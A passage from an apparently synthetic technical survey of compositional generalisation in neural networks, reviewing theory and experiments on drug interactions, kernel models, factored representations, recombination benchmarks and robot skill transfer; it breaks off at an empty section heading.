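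Suppose a person's response to doses x and y of two drugs is g(x + y + ε), where g is an unknown increasing function and ε is the person's sensitivity, which follows a standard normal distribution. Without either drug, a person with median sensitivity has a response of g(0), and a person whose sensitivity is two standard deviations above the median has a response of g(2). The median response to one unit of each drug is also g(2), so it can be estimated from the untreated group.

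If g is the exponential function, the untreated median is 1 and the median with one unit of either drug is about 2.72. An additive rule predicts 2.72 + 2.72 − 1 = 4.44 for one unit of each. The correct median is about 7.39, which equals the response of an untreated person two standard deviations above the median.

Their full model has separate effects for each factor and one or more interaction terms of this type:

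Y = f₁(X₁) + … + fₚ(Xₚ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·X + hₖ(ε))

Each βₖ·X is a weighted sum of the factors, and each hₖ turns the same random number ε into noise for that term. Two assumptions matter most. First, the noise must enter inside the interaction function, where it acts like an extra dose, and must have an unlimited range. Second, the sum of the interaction terms must always increase with ε. Someone at the 90th percentile of the response is then also at the 90th percentile of the noise, so responses can be matched between doses.

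If the variation came from measurement error added after the drugs had acted, it would carry no information about g, so the method would have no basis for predicting the joint effect. The main theorem also limits each gₖ to sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, excluding pure polynomials. Each interaction term must involve a different set of factors, and the terms' noise functions must grow at different rates.

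Šola and colleagues tested the method on two large sets of experiments on cancer cells treated with drugs. The models trained only on single drugs and then predicted the effects of combinations. The table gives the mean squared error in units of the variance of the single-drug responses.

| Method | O'Neil (38 drugs) | ALMANAC (101 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| new method | 1.045 | 0.820 |
| additive neural network | 1.675 | 0.731 |
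| ordinary neural network | 2.519 | 0.807 |
| linear regression | 1.759 | 0.869 |

The new method clearly gave the best predictions on the first collection but did worse than the additive network on the second, which had over 100 times as many single-drug measurements. More data of the same kind did not make up for a less suitable assumption. Even the better predictions had errors almost as large as the spread of the single-drug responses, or larger.

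Another experiment tested predictions of how well neural networks would perform under new combinations of five training settings. The training data had 39 cases, and in each one at most one setting differed from its middle value. The new method had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, although every test case lay outside the convex hull of the training data. The theory doesn't yet establish how much data the method needs, and the networks that implement it don't enforce all of its assumptions.

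### Generating unseen environments

Aragam and colleagues allow the components to interact in any way in the output, as long as the function that turns hidden quantities into data is invertible and never stretches or shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. Each training environment is either the base condition or a single shift. They prove that as the data from each environment grow, the distribution a suitable neural network produces for any combination of shifts approaches the true one.

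The shifts make this possible because they let us recover the hidden quantities. Suppose the first quantity, z, has a mean of 0 in the base environment and 2 in the shifted one, with a variance of 1 in both. If we ignore measurement noise, an output produced by z is e^(2z − 2) times as common in the shifted environment as in the base one, so an output that is equally common in both must come from z = 1. Comparing environments this way recovers each quantity in turn, however complicated the generator is.

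The guarantee also relies on the normal distributions never falling to zero, so unlimited data would include even the combinations that the researchers call unseen. The theorem does not apply to combinations that training strictly excludes.

With limited data, coverage can be very thin. If the shift is 5 standard deviations, two quantities are both at 5 or above in only about one in seven million draws from a shifted environment. The theorem shows that the error goes to zero but not how fast, and Aragam and colleagues report no experiments. The theorem also requires as many outputs as hidden quantities, so it doesn't apply to pictures like those of the two balls.

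### Interactions in biological data

Predicting an interaction wrongly can be worse than ignoring it. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) compared methods that predict how cells respond when researchers alter two genes at once. The training data included each gene altered alone but not the pair altered together. The simplest method ignored interactions and added the two single-gene effects. None of the six neural networks had a lower average error than this method on either of two datasets, though ridge regression, a simple linear method, did slightly better on both.

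The additive method did best even though the genes interact. Interactions made up 68% of the total effect in one dataset, and in the other they were about as large as the total effect. The networks predicted interactions, but often the wrong ones. For GEARS, a network designed for this task, the predictions farthest from the additive prediction were almost always the least accurate. This is partly because a prediction far from a fairly good one is likely to be far from the truth. The pattern was much weaker for the 20 genes that responded most strongly.

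Gijsen and colleagues found that generative models can produce interactions that are absent from the system being modeled. They simulated the light signal that a wearable device uses to measure a pulse. This signal depends on the amounts of melanin and blood in the skin. They trained models on most combinations of the two amounts and withheld one corner of the range. When they removed the interaction between melanin and blood from the simulator, the models still produced one in the withheld corner, up to about a fifth the size of the original.

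With the interaction present, success depended on which corner was withheld. The models recovered essentially all of it when both amounts were high but only 31% when both were low, although the two corners were equally far from the training data. A rule that was additive after taking logarithms fitted the training data and held in the high corner, but it failed in the low corner, which was near a physical limit.

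The scale of the output mattered here too. When Gijsen and colleagues converted the signals for the high corner into the ratio researchers use to measure pulse strength, the models recovered only half of the interaction and added a false pattern almost twice as large as the true one. A model can predict the interaction correctly in the raw signal but get it wrong in the quantity researchers care about.

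In tests on pairs of genes, the model recovered 66% of the interaction when training included other pairs with the same genes, compared with 41% when it didn't. Both genes in each test pair were familiar in either case, but the other pairs gave the model some evidence of how those genes interact.

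## What networks do without a built-in composition rule

Most networks have to learn both the components and how they combine from the same data. The ordinary network in the sprite experiment failed at this when training kept one sprite fixed at a time, but did well after training on random combinations. Success depends on the training combinations and on the network's features, which are the internal numbers its last layer uses to calculate the output.

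### Networks with fixed features

The easiest networks to analyse are those whose features stay fixed during training. Such a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its features, and training adjusts only the weights the last layer uses to add them up. This is a kernel model, which predicts by comparing a new input's features with those of each training example. Very wide networks behave almost like kernel models even when training can adjust all their weights.

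Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyze how kernel models handle unseen combinations. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. One-hot codes have this property and keep it after passing through an extremely wide network with random weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, under this assumption, the model's output is the sum of one value for each familiar component of the input and one for each conjunction, a group of its components that occurred together in training.

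Suppose a model has one feature for blue, one for square and one for blue and square together. All weights start at zero, and a weight changes only if its feature is active in some training example. If training includes no blue squares, the combined feature's weight stays at zero. Marcus's network failed on odd numbers for a similar reason, but here "blue" and "square" each have a trained weight.

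With two factors, the output for an unseen combination is therefore one value for the colour plus one for the shape. The model can memorize any outputs for the training combinations, however strongly colour and shape interact, but for a new combination it can only add the two values.

With three factors, the model can also use pairs of components. Suppose the input is a coloured shape together with an instruction to judge it either by colour or by shape. Red and square mean "yes", and blue and circle mean "no". Training covers everything except blue squares:

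| Instruction | Red square | Red circle | Blue circle | Blue square (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge by colour | yes | yes | no | no |
| judge by shape | yes | no | no | yes |

A model can solve this task by adding one value for each pair of components, because training contains every pairing of an instruction with a colour or a shape. One value per component would not be enough, since the instruction determines whether colour or shape matters. The model can give +1 to "judge by colour" with red and to "judge by shape" with square, −1 to "judge by colour" with blue and to "judge by shape" with circle, and zero to every other pair. A blue square then correctly totals −1 under the colour instruction and +1 under the shape instruction, even though training never paired blue with square. If training had never paired "judge by shape" with squares, a pair this solution depends on would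 have been missing.

The theory rules out some simple tasks altogether. One is transitive equivalence, where a model has to infer from "A matches B" and "B matches C" that A matches C. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and training leaves out all four pairs that take one item from {A, D} and the other from {C, F}. The outputs for these pairs are sums of one value per item, so:

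f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

The two pairs on the left match and should have high outputs, while the two on the right do not match and should have low ones, so the equation cannot hold. More training on the other pairs would not help. But a kernel model can often learn an ordering. Given "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C", it can infer that A is taller than C by giving each item a height and subtracting one height from the other.

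This limit applies to networks with fixed features, not all networks. In an earlier version of their work, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) showed that networks that change their features during training can solve transitive equivalence. They attributed this to the networks' tendency to learn internal representations with few dimensions.

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a task where networks had to infer a hidden variable from a stream of clues. Recurrent networks with fixed random connections and a trained last layer did only as well as an observer who ignores interactions between the hidden variables. Fully trained networks reached the best possible performance.

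### Failures on solvable tasks

Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways a kernel model can fail even when some choice of values would solve the task. Both depend on the training data as well as the features.

They call the first a memorization leak. Suppose nine symbols stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and a model has to learn to add them. Training contains only pairs in which at least one symbol stands for 0. The model could learn the correct value of each symbol and ignore the features for pairs. But gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares, and those weights produce each answer from all the active features, including the ones for pairs.

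The model might learn 3 + 0 = 3 by giving 2 to the symbol for 3 and 1 to the pair. It would then answer 4 when asked for 3 + 3, because each symbol contributes 2 and the new pair contributes nothing. All its answers for new pairs are too small by the same factor:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of symbols that training pairs with every other symbol, and S is the share of the representation that encodes each single component. If the features encode no pairs, S is 0.5 and m is 1, so the answers are exact. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is 2/3. Raising p to 4 would raise m to 8/9.

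Nothing else affects m, so it doesn't matter whether the test requires only interpolation between numbers or also extrapolation beyond them. The features don't encode the order of the numbers, since the symbol for 3 is as similar to the symbol for −4 as to the symbol for 2.

The second failure, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a shortcut bias, can occur in the task with instructions. In the table above, the training answer is "yes" for two of the three shapes under "judge by colour", and "no" for two of the three under "judge by shape". A model that uses only the instruction is therefore right on two thirds of the training examples, and it can memorize the exceptions. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for a blue square under both instructions.

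Lippl and Stachenfeld used a larger version of this task, with six values per feature. When training left out every combination corresponding to the blue square, kernel models succeeded only if their features encoded pairs strongly relative to single components. The strength of this encoding depended on details such as the number of layers. Each model got either all or none of the test cases right. When training left out only some of these combinations, the instruction predicted just 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

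They then trained ordinary image networks on similar tasks, using pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs in place of symbols. These networks could change their features, but the theory still described much of their behaviour. Their sums for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, which moved closer to 1 when training included more combinations. Placing the two digits farther apart also helped, apparently because the network then encoded them more separately. There was no systematic difference between tests that required extrapolation and tests that did not, with one exception at the largest training set. On the task with instructions, the networks did worse than chance when all the critical combinations were missing from training and better than chance when only some were.

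### Features that add up

If a network can change its features, it may find ones that make recombination easy. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, study linearly factored features, which are sums of one list of numbers per component:

features(blue square) = u(blue) + v(square)

The picture itself doesn't have to be a sum. The network only has to turn it into numbers that are.

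Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch to name two factors of a picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Both factors had the same number of values, and training paired each value with k values of the other factor. This let them change the number of combinations without changing the number of pictures. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training pictures, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66.0% when k was four and 95.1% when k was eight. They chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations, which somewhat inflates these figures.

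Adding more pictures of the same combinations helped much less. With three values per factor and one partner per value, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones, even with four times as many pictures. This is only weak evidence that more data doesn't help, because if every red object is a square and every blue object is a circle, the network cannot learn from the pictures whether the label "red" refers to colour or shape. More pictures also did not help in a fairer test, which used photographs of real objects and gave each value two partners.

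As the share of combinations in training rose, the features went through three phases:

- **Below about 10%:** even a new linear classifier, trained on the features of all combinations, named the components with less than 80% accuracy. The original network did no better than chance on unseen combinations.
- **From about 25% to 75%:** the new classifier could name every component, but the original network reached only 60–80% on unseen combinations.
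- **Above about 75%:** the features were close to linearly factored, with sums of component vectors explaining over 80% of their variance. Accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

In the middle phase, the features contain the information about both components, but the network's last layer decodes it incorrectly for new combinations. Linear factoring and accuracy rise together, which suggests that factoring helps improve accuracy. But adding combinations to the training set also leaves fewer and less unusual ones for the test, which could also raise accuracy, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

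### Why two combinations per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues also prove that if the features are already linearly factored, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that identifies both components of every unseen combination. With 100 values per factor, that is 200 of the 10,000 combinations. The proof also requires the component vectors to point in sufficiently independent directions, which is impossible if there are too many values for the number of features.

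The proof averages the features of each training combination and solves linear equations for the component vectors. Adding the vectors for the components of any unseen combination gives its features. This is the same calculation as for the price of a blue square, but with a list of numbers instead of a single number.

It therefore still requires connected training combinations. The proof uses the combinations (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (n, n) and (n, 1), which form a single closed loop through every value of both factors. Two combinations per value are not enough in general. Suppose training includes every combination of two colours with two shapes, and every combination of two other colours with two other shapes. Each value then appears in two combinations, but no chain of shared values links the two groups, so the features of a combination that takes its colour from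 one group and its shape from the other remain unknown.

Linear factoring requires the features to be additive, but not the picture or the final answer. The theorem doesn't explain how a network learns such features, and the experiments suggest that learning them takes far more than two combinations per value.

Networks already trained on large image collections might have learned component vectors. Uselis and colleagues tested several such networks, including CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures without labels. They estimated the vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify unseen combinations. On every dataset, the best network identified at least one of the two factors with over 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colours, while DINOv2, the second version of DINO, did best on properties such as shape and orientation. None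 of the networks had perfectly factored features.

The researchers also trained small classifiers on these networks' features, and the classifiers still needed training on many combinations to be accurate. On a set of unusual shapes and colours, as the share of combinations in training rose from 25% to 93%, the accuracy of a nonlinear classifier rose from 70% to 95% with DINOv2's features and from 64% to 84% with CLIP's.

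### Why the directions should be at right angles

Ordinary training may not find the right classifier even when the features are linearly factored. Suppose each picture has two features, which place a red circle at (0, 0), a red square at (2, 0), a blue circle at (1, 1) and a blue square at (3, 1). These features are linearly factored because changing red to blue always adds (1, 1) and changing a circle to a square always adds (2, 0). A horizontal boundary at height 0.5 separates the two red pictures from the two blue ones.

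When a colour classifier is trained on the red circle, the blue circle and the blue square, gradient descent on the usual classification loss moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two colours. The closest points of opposite colours are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so this boundary is the line halfway between them, where the two features sum to 1. The red square's features sum to 2, so it falls on the blue side.

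If blue added (0, 1) instead, the colour and shape directions would be perpendicular. The horizontal boundary would then have the widest gap around it, and the classifier would classify the red square correctly.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers prove a general version of this result for factors with two values each. They fix the features and retrain a linear classifier on different sets of combinations. One version of the theorem uses every set whose size is one more than half the total number of combinations, and the other uses every set that contains a starting combination and the combinations that differ from it in one factor. If the classifier always identifies every component correctly and gives the same probabilities whichever set it was trained on, then the features must be linearly factored,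 and the directions for different factors must be at right angles. Features with these properties are also enough for the classifier to succeed in this setting.

The word "requires" in the title depends on these strict demands. A network trained once can recombine well even if some retrainings would change its probabilities. The theorem also keeps the features fixed, although a different training set would normally change them too.

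Existing image networks only partly meet the conditions. In CLIP, DINO and similar models, sums of component vectors explained about 40–60% of the variance in the relevant features. The average cosine between directions for different factors was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network (0 means a right angle). Models whose features were closer to additive were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

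### More combinations or more examples

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scale leads to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks recombine well once the data and the network are large enough. They increased the data by adding new combinations, which Uselis and colleagues would call diversity, so their result does not contradict the finding that data quantity matters little.

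The components are modules, each a table of connection weights. Adding the weights of a few modules produces a small network, which defines a task. A larger network receives a description of the task and an input, and has to produce the small network's output. The modules' weights add, but their effects on the output do not, because a nonlinear step follows. This process is not built into the larger network.

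The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Bigger networks also did better on unseen tasks, although they had more capacity to memorize. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained at least 95% of the variance in the correct outputs on unseen tasks, whether the task description listed the modules, named them in a sentence or gave examples of the task.

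Redhardt and colleagues also prove that an ordinary network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorizing the tasks one by one would take exponentially many. The experiments suggest that training often finds such a compact solution.

Success also requires that every module occur in the training tasks and that no group of modules occur only with one another. These conditions correspond to familiar components and connected combinations, and no learner is sure to succeed without them. In the experiments, breaking either condition hurt performance. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few rare caused a noticeable drop.

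When recombination succeeded, a linear classifier could usually read the modules from the network's internal activity. In networks that failed, this information faded in the deeper layers, even when the input listed the modules directly. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on types of prompt whose parts were easier to read from their internal activity.

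In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues separated the number of examples from the number of combinations. Their dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, contains questions about computer-drawn scenes of blocks that vary in size, colour, material and shape. For each of 29 pairs of properties, such as "rubber" and "cylinder", they removed the pair from the training pictures and questions. They then measured the gap between a model's accuracy on questions with seen pairs and its accuracy on questions with the missing pair.

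For LXMERT, a transformer that processes pictures and text together, the average gap levelled off at 5–6 percentage points as the training set grew to 560,000 questions. But the gap depended strongly on how many combinations the two types of property allow. Two materials and three shapes allow only six, and the gap for these levelled off at 7–14 points. With 16 or more combinations, as for material and colour, the gap was usually close to zero. The more varied cases also had fewer examples of each combination, so the number of examples per combination can't explain the smaller gap.

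With only one pair missing, the training combinations are still connected, so a lack of connection can't explain the larger gaps either. Larger tables do provide more evidence about the missing pair. In the connectivity drawing, a missing pair of material and shape has two paths of three lines between its components, while a missing pair of colour and shape has 14 such paths. The extra evidence may be one reason diversity helps, though the experiment doesn't test this.

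Another explanation is that colours are easier to recombine, since the dataset has eight colours but only two or three values of everything else. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the gaps follow the number of combinations even among pairs without colour, but those pairs allow only four or six combinations. The digit experiment by Uselis and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it changed the number of combinations while keeping the same two factors.

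### One fact that completes the evidence

Sometimes a single new combination matters more than any amount of further training. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, demonstrates this with networks that learn relations between places. The network gives each place a position in a 16-dimensional space and each relation a displacement, so the fact that relation x leads from a to b means:

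position(a) + x = position(b)

In the simulated world, taking relation x and then relation y always leads to the same place as taking relation z. If x were a step north and y a step east, z would be the diagonal step. The networks follow a relation by adding its displacement, so addition is built in, but they have to learn z = x + y from the facts.

In the main experiment, the training facts included 16 two-step paths, each an x-step followed by a y-step, and four z-steps between places that were not on any of the paths. Apart from the z-steps themselves, the network had information about where those steps began but not where they ended. All three relations were familiar, but the training facts fit any displacement for z, as long as the four end points moved with it.

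Rydel's ambiguity measure, ρ, shows whether the training facts determine a rule. The rule can be written as a list of coefficients: +1 for x, +1 for y, −1 for z and 0 for every place. ρ is the length of the part of this list that lies along changes the training facts leave free, divided by the length of the whole list, √3.

Here the only free change moves z and the four end points by the same amount. Its list has five equal entries, so its length is √5, and the part of the rule along it has length 1/√5. Dividing by √3 gives 1/√15, or about 0.258, which matches Rydel's reported 0.2582.

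The measure is zero exactly when the facts determine the rule, but its nonzero values are hard to interpret. For example, with 99 separate z-steps instead of four, the same calculation gives about 0.06, although z would be just as free as before.

Rydel then added one linking fact, a z-step from the start to the end of one of the known paths. This reduced ρ to zero, apart from rounding error. Copies of the networks continued training without the link. The table shows accuracy on unseen z-steps after 2,000 more passes through the training facts, averaged over 200 simulated worlds.

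| Layers | With the linking fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 2.6% |

The networks with one layer were still learning at that point, and with more training they all passed 90%.

In another experiment, a single fact connected two separate grids of nine places each. Before learning this fact, the networks correctly answered, on average, at most one of 80 questions about routes between the grids. After learning it, they eventually averaged between 77.8 and 80. The connectivity test applies here because the link fixes the position of the whole second grid relative to the first. The networks usually lost some facts they had already learned while learning the link, but nearly all the affected networks recovered them.

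Poor accuracy on unseen combinations can mean that a network needs more training rather than more facts. Rydel also trained networks on 16 rules that the facts did determine. The one-layer networks learned them all, but typically took from 4,000 passes for the fastest rule to over 21,000 for the slowest. Halfway through training, a slow rule can look like one that the data leave open, but only accuracy on the slow rule will improve with more training on the same facts.

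## Experiments that compare recombination with interpolation and extrapolation

Most of the experiments so far tested only recombination. Researchers have to test the same networks on recombination, interpolation and extrapolation to see which of the other two recombination resembles more. The results depend heavily on which pictures they leave out of training.

### One benchmark with four splits

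Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks on the random, composition, interpolation and extrapolation splits described earlier. They used four sets of pictures:

- **dSprites:** small black-and-white shapes that vary in size, orientation and position.
- **Shapes3D:** computer-drawn scenes of one object in a room.
- **CelebGlow:** generated faces that vary in smile, hair colour and age.
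- **MPI3D:** photographs of objects attached to a robot arm.

They compared 17 kinds of network. Four learned a compact code for the pictures with little or no labelling, ten trained from scratch on labelled pictures, and three had already trained on a large collection of photographs. The table gives the median R² across all 17 networks, multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

| Pictures | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
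|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 46.2 |
| CelebGlow | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.8 | 49.1 |
| dSprites | 86.7 | 33.0 | 81.7 | 56.9 |
| MPI3D | 98.6 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 |

Recombination did not consistently behave like interpolation or extrapolation. It was as easy as the random baseline on Shapes3D, fell between interpolation and extrapolation on CelebGlow, and was harder than extrapolation on dSprites. On MPI3D it matched interpolation, but only because the networks did badly at both.

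Part of the difficulty on dSprites is that a square looks the same after a quarter turn. When the researchers limited rotations to less than 90 degrees, both medians rose, to 53.3 for composition and 68.6 for extrapolation.

The extrapolation scores are also higher than they would be if they measured only unseen values, because each score is an average over all the factors in a picture, and many of those are within the training range. In a separate test with only one factor out of range, the networks predicted the other factors almost as well as usual, but their predictions for the out-of-range factor were too close to the training average.

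The interpolation scores on MPI3D may be too low for a different reason. The skipped values include one of six object colours and one of three background colours, and it is unclear what it means for one of these colours to lie between two others.

### How much of each combination was new

The composition splits also differ between datasets. On MPI3D, the training set contained every picture in which the object's horizontal or vertical position was among the lowest six of 40 values. The test set contained all the others, so it paired positions that had never occurred together in training.

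On dSprites, the same rule covered orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The training set contained every picture in which at least one of these was low. High horizontal and vertical positions therefore occurred together when the orientation was low. Every pair of values was familiar, and only combinations of all three were new. On Shapes3D, the rule covered four factors, so every group of three values was familiar too.

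The median composition score fell from 99.8 on Shapes3D to 33.0 on dSprites and 23.8 on MPI3D. The datasets rank in the same order by the size of their smallest new group of values, which fits the idea that recombination is easier when more of the components have already occurred together. Schott and colleagues suggest that object position may also explain the difference. The floor, walls and object in Shapes3D are always in about the same place, so a network can get each colour from a fixed spot, whereas in MPI3D it first has to locate the object. Both explanations could be true, and these results can't separate their effects.

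The dSprites split also poses a problem for using the convex hull to predict difficulty. If we treat orientation as an ordinary scale, about 81% of the test combinations lie inside the hull of the training combinations, so most of this test would count as interpolation. Yet the median network did worse on it than on the extrapolation test.

Schott and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce the true factor values, giving it those values as input instead of pictures. It scored above 99 on every split, including extrapolation. Copying numbers is a simple task, but the result shows that the last stage of their compact-code models could handle every split if the earlier stages recovered the factors correctly.

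Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested autoencoders on extrapolation and two forms of recombination, using dSprites and Shapes3D. The milder form left out a corner of the space of factor values from the training data. The stricter form, "recombination-to-range", left out every picture that paired certain values of two factors, such as squares in the right half of the picture. The networks had limited success, and those with more disentangled codes, in which each number tracks a single factor, did not reliably recombine better.

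### The same components with different gaps

In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) varied the position of the missing combinations while keeping the components the same. In their game, one network sees a picture of a heart and sends a message, and a second network uses the message to find that picture among others.

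In the main comparison, the hearts varied in horizontal position, vertical position and orientation, with eight values each. The researchers marked four values of each factor and withheld every combination that contained at least two marked values. This left 256 combinations for training and 256 for the test, and every value still occurred in training. The marked values alternated with the others along each scale in the task the researchers call "interpolation", and were the first four values of each scale in the task they call "extrapolation". They warn against confusing these names with the ordinary meanings of the words.

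With pictures, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger when the marked values were grouped together. The researchers also set a threshold of 38% test accuracy (guessing would give about 1.6%) for networks with a generous limit on message length and vocabulary. Networks trained on the alternating split reached it and those trained on the grouped split did not, although all of them had at least 80% accuracy in training.

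With one-hot codes instead of pictures, the choice of split made no significant difference. This is expected, because one-hot codes contain no information about order. Renaming the values turns one split into the other, so the two splits pose the same problem to the network. In pictures, by contrast, neighbouring positions look alike.

The convex hull of the factor values fits the result for pictures. If the values of each factor are numbered from 0 to 7, 234 of the 256 test combinations lie inside the hull in the alternating split, compared with 76 in the grouped split. An account based only on familiar components and the connectivity test would both predict no difference between the splits, because neither depends on the order of the values.

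But the same hull gives the wrong prediction for the one-hot codes, where the split did not matter. The hull of the codes themselves predicts difficulty better there because it excludes every test combination in both splits. A hull used to predict difficulty therefore has to be computed in a space that reflects which inputs the network treats as similar.

Nearness to the training data could also explain the result for pictures. In the alternating split, every marked value is next to an unmarked one, whereas in the grouped split a marked value can be four steps from the nearest unmarked one. The test combinations in the grouped split are therefore both farther from the training data and more often outside the hull.

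### Changing how many components occur together

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks to measure how recombination depends on the overlap between training and test data. They call their method orthotopic evaluation, after the orthotope, a box in any number of dimensions.

The method sets a threshold for each factor, and values above it count as high. A training picture may contain at most c high values. If c is 0, high values never occur in training. If c is 1, a test picture in which every value is high shares just one value with the most similar training picture. If c is 2, it shares two. The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the training set always contained about 60% of the pictures.

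The table shows results for Shapes3D, where the network has to identify five factors in each picture. Its answer counts as correct only if it gets all five right.

| Network | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a standard image network | 0% | 85.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on photographs | 0% | 62.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 95.0% |
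| Simple network without image-specific layers | 0% | 68.8% | 79.8% | 61.9% | 55.0% |
| Separate network for each factor | 0% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

All four networks were almost perfect on new pictures of familiar combinations. On unseen combinations, most networks did better as c increased, though the simple network got worse after c = 2.

The zeros are weak evidence about extrapolation because these networks have one output for each value, and with c = 0 the output for an unseen value is never the correct answer in training. Marcus found the same problem with the last digit of odd numbers. Schott and colleagues avoided it by having their networks estimate a number, and those networks did not fail as completely.

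Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the effect of c to the overlap between the training and test sets, because the amount of training data stays the same. But c also changes how many test combinations lie outside the hull. With three numerical factors that each have many values, at least half of the test combinations lie outside the hull when c is 1, but only about a sixth do when c is 2. The improvement could come from more overlap, a larger hull or both.

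The network's design also affected the scores. With c = 1, a standard ResNet-18 scored 11.3% on I-RAVEN, a set of simple drawings from a visual reasoning test, while a model with a separate network for each factor scored 76.1%. On MPI3D the scores were 41.6% and 70.8%. Separate networks make a model several times larger, so the researchers also tried giving each factor its own first layer and sharing most of the rest. This design added at most 16% to the model's size and scored 66.2% on I-RAVEN and 54.0% on MPI3D. Each classification gives all these tests the same label, since the combinations are identical.

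### Binding each value to its factor

Another way to keep the factors apart is to build the separation into the network's internal code. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, do this with tensor products. They represent each factor by one list of numbers, called a role, and each value by another, called a filler. Multiplying every number in the role by every number in the filler gives a table that binds them together. The code for a red square is the sum of two such tables:

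O = r(colour) ⊗ f(red) + r(shape) ⊗ f(square)

The network reads the colour by multiplying O by r(colour). The roles have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the shape term disappears and only f(red) remains. This works whether or not red and square have occurred together.

The task, adapted from later work by Montero and colleagues, is to copy one factor from one object to another. For a green square, a red circle and the instruction to change the colour, the correct output is a red square. The researchers withheld red squares in one split, squares on the right in another, and large shapes on the right in a third.

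In all the tests with red squares, one layer of the new kind had a lower error than one ordinary attention layer (the main building block of a transformer) or one layer of a residual network. However, all the networks received the true factor values and did not have to work them out from pictures. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the advantage might not persist in networks with many layers.

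They also tested what they call interacting factors, because Montero and colleagues had found that networks can separate factors well and still fail to recombine those that interact. In one case, they included the sum of size and position as an extra number in the code. Changing the size then changes two parts of the output, but the new number is still additive, so this case is less difficult than the interactions discussed earlier.

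### Robots that have to combine known skills

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested recombination in models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot had to pick up one of four coloured cubes and put it on one of four coloured plates. The demonstrations included only the four combinations with matching colours, 50 times each. The test included the other 12 combinations.

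The table compares standard fine-tuning of the whole model with their own method, CRAFT, in simulation. It gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Standard, demonstrated | Standard, undemonstrated | CRAFT, demonstrated | CRAFT, undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 99.0 | 84.2 |
| π0 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 94.0 | 64.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8 | 1.1 | 99.0 | 72.1 |

The connectivity test makes the low scores after standard fine-tuning less surprising. In the demonstrations, each cube colour occurs with only one plate colour, so the combinations form four separate pairs. A robot that puts every cube on the plate of the same colour, whatever the instruction, would match all the demonstrations. In one trial with a real robot, the standard model was told to put a blue cube on a green plate but put it on the blue plate.

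All three models had trained on other data first, so the demonstrations are not their only source of information. Fine-tuning that changes less of the original model raised π0.5 to 46.3% on undemonstrated combinations, which suggests that full fine-tuning had overwritten something useful. The same change did not help π0 and barely helped GR00T.

CRAFT adds the assumption that a skill, such as placing an object on the green plate, stays the same whatever came before it. The model learns one internal code for the skill currently required and another for the camera image. During training, the method keeps a demonstrated scene but changes the instruction to an undemonstrated combination. No recording shows the right movements for the new instruction in that scene, so the method finds a demonstration of the required skill elsewhere. It inserts the skill code from the changed instruction and trains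 the model to produce the movements in that demonstration.

Training therefore includes the instructions for undemonstrated combinations, but not recorded movements for them. Although this makes the test easier than one with entirely new combinations, it also shows that the existing demonstrations contain more useful information than standard fine-tuning extracts.

With CRAFT, π0.5 succeeded on a real robot in 43 of 60 attempts at combinations that had not been demonstrated, compared with 9 of 60 without it. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at demonstrated combinations. In a longer and harder simulated task, the robot also had to press a coloured button. Models with CRAFT succeeded in 32% to 63% of attempts at undemonstrated combinations, depending on the model, while models given full standard fine-tuning succeeded in about 1% or less.

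### How the predictions compare with the results

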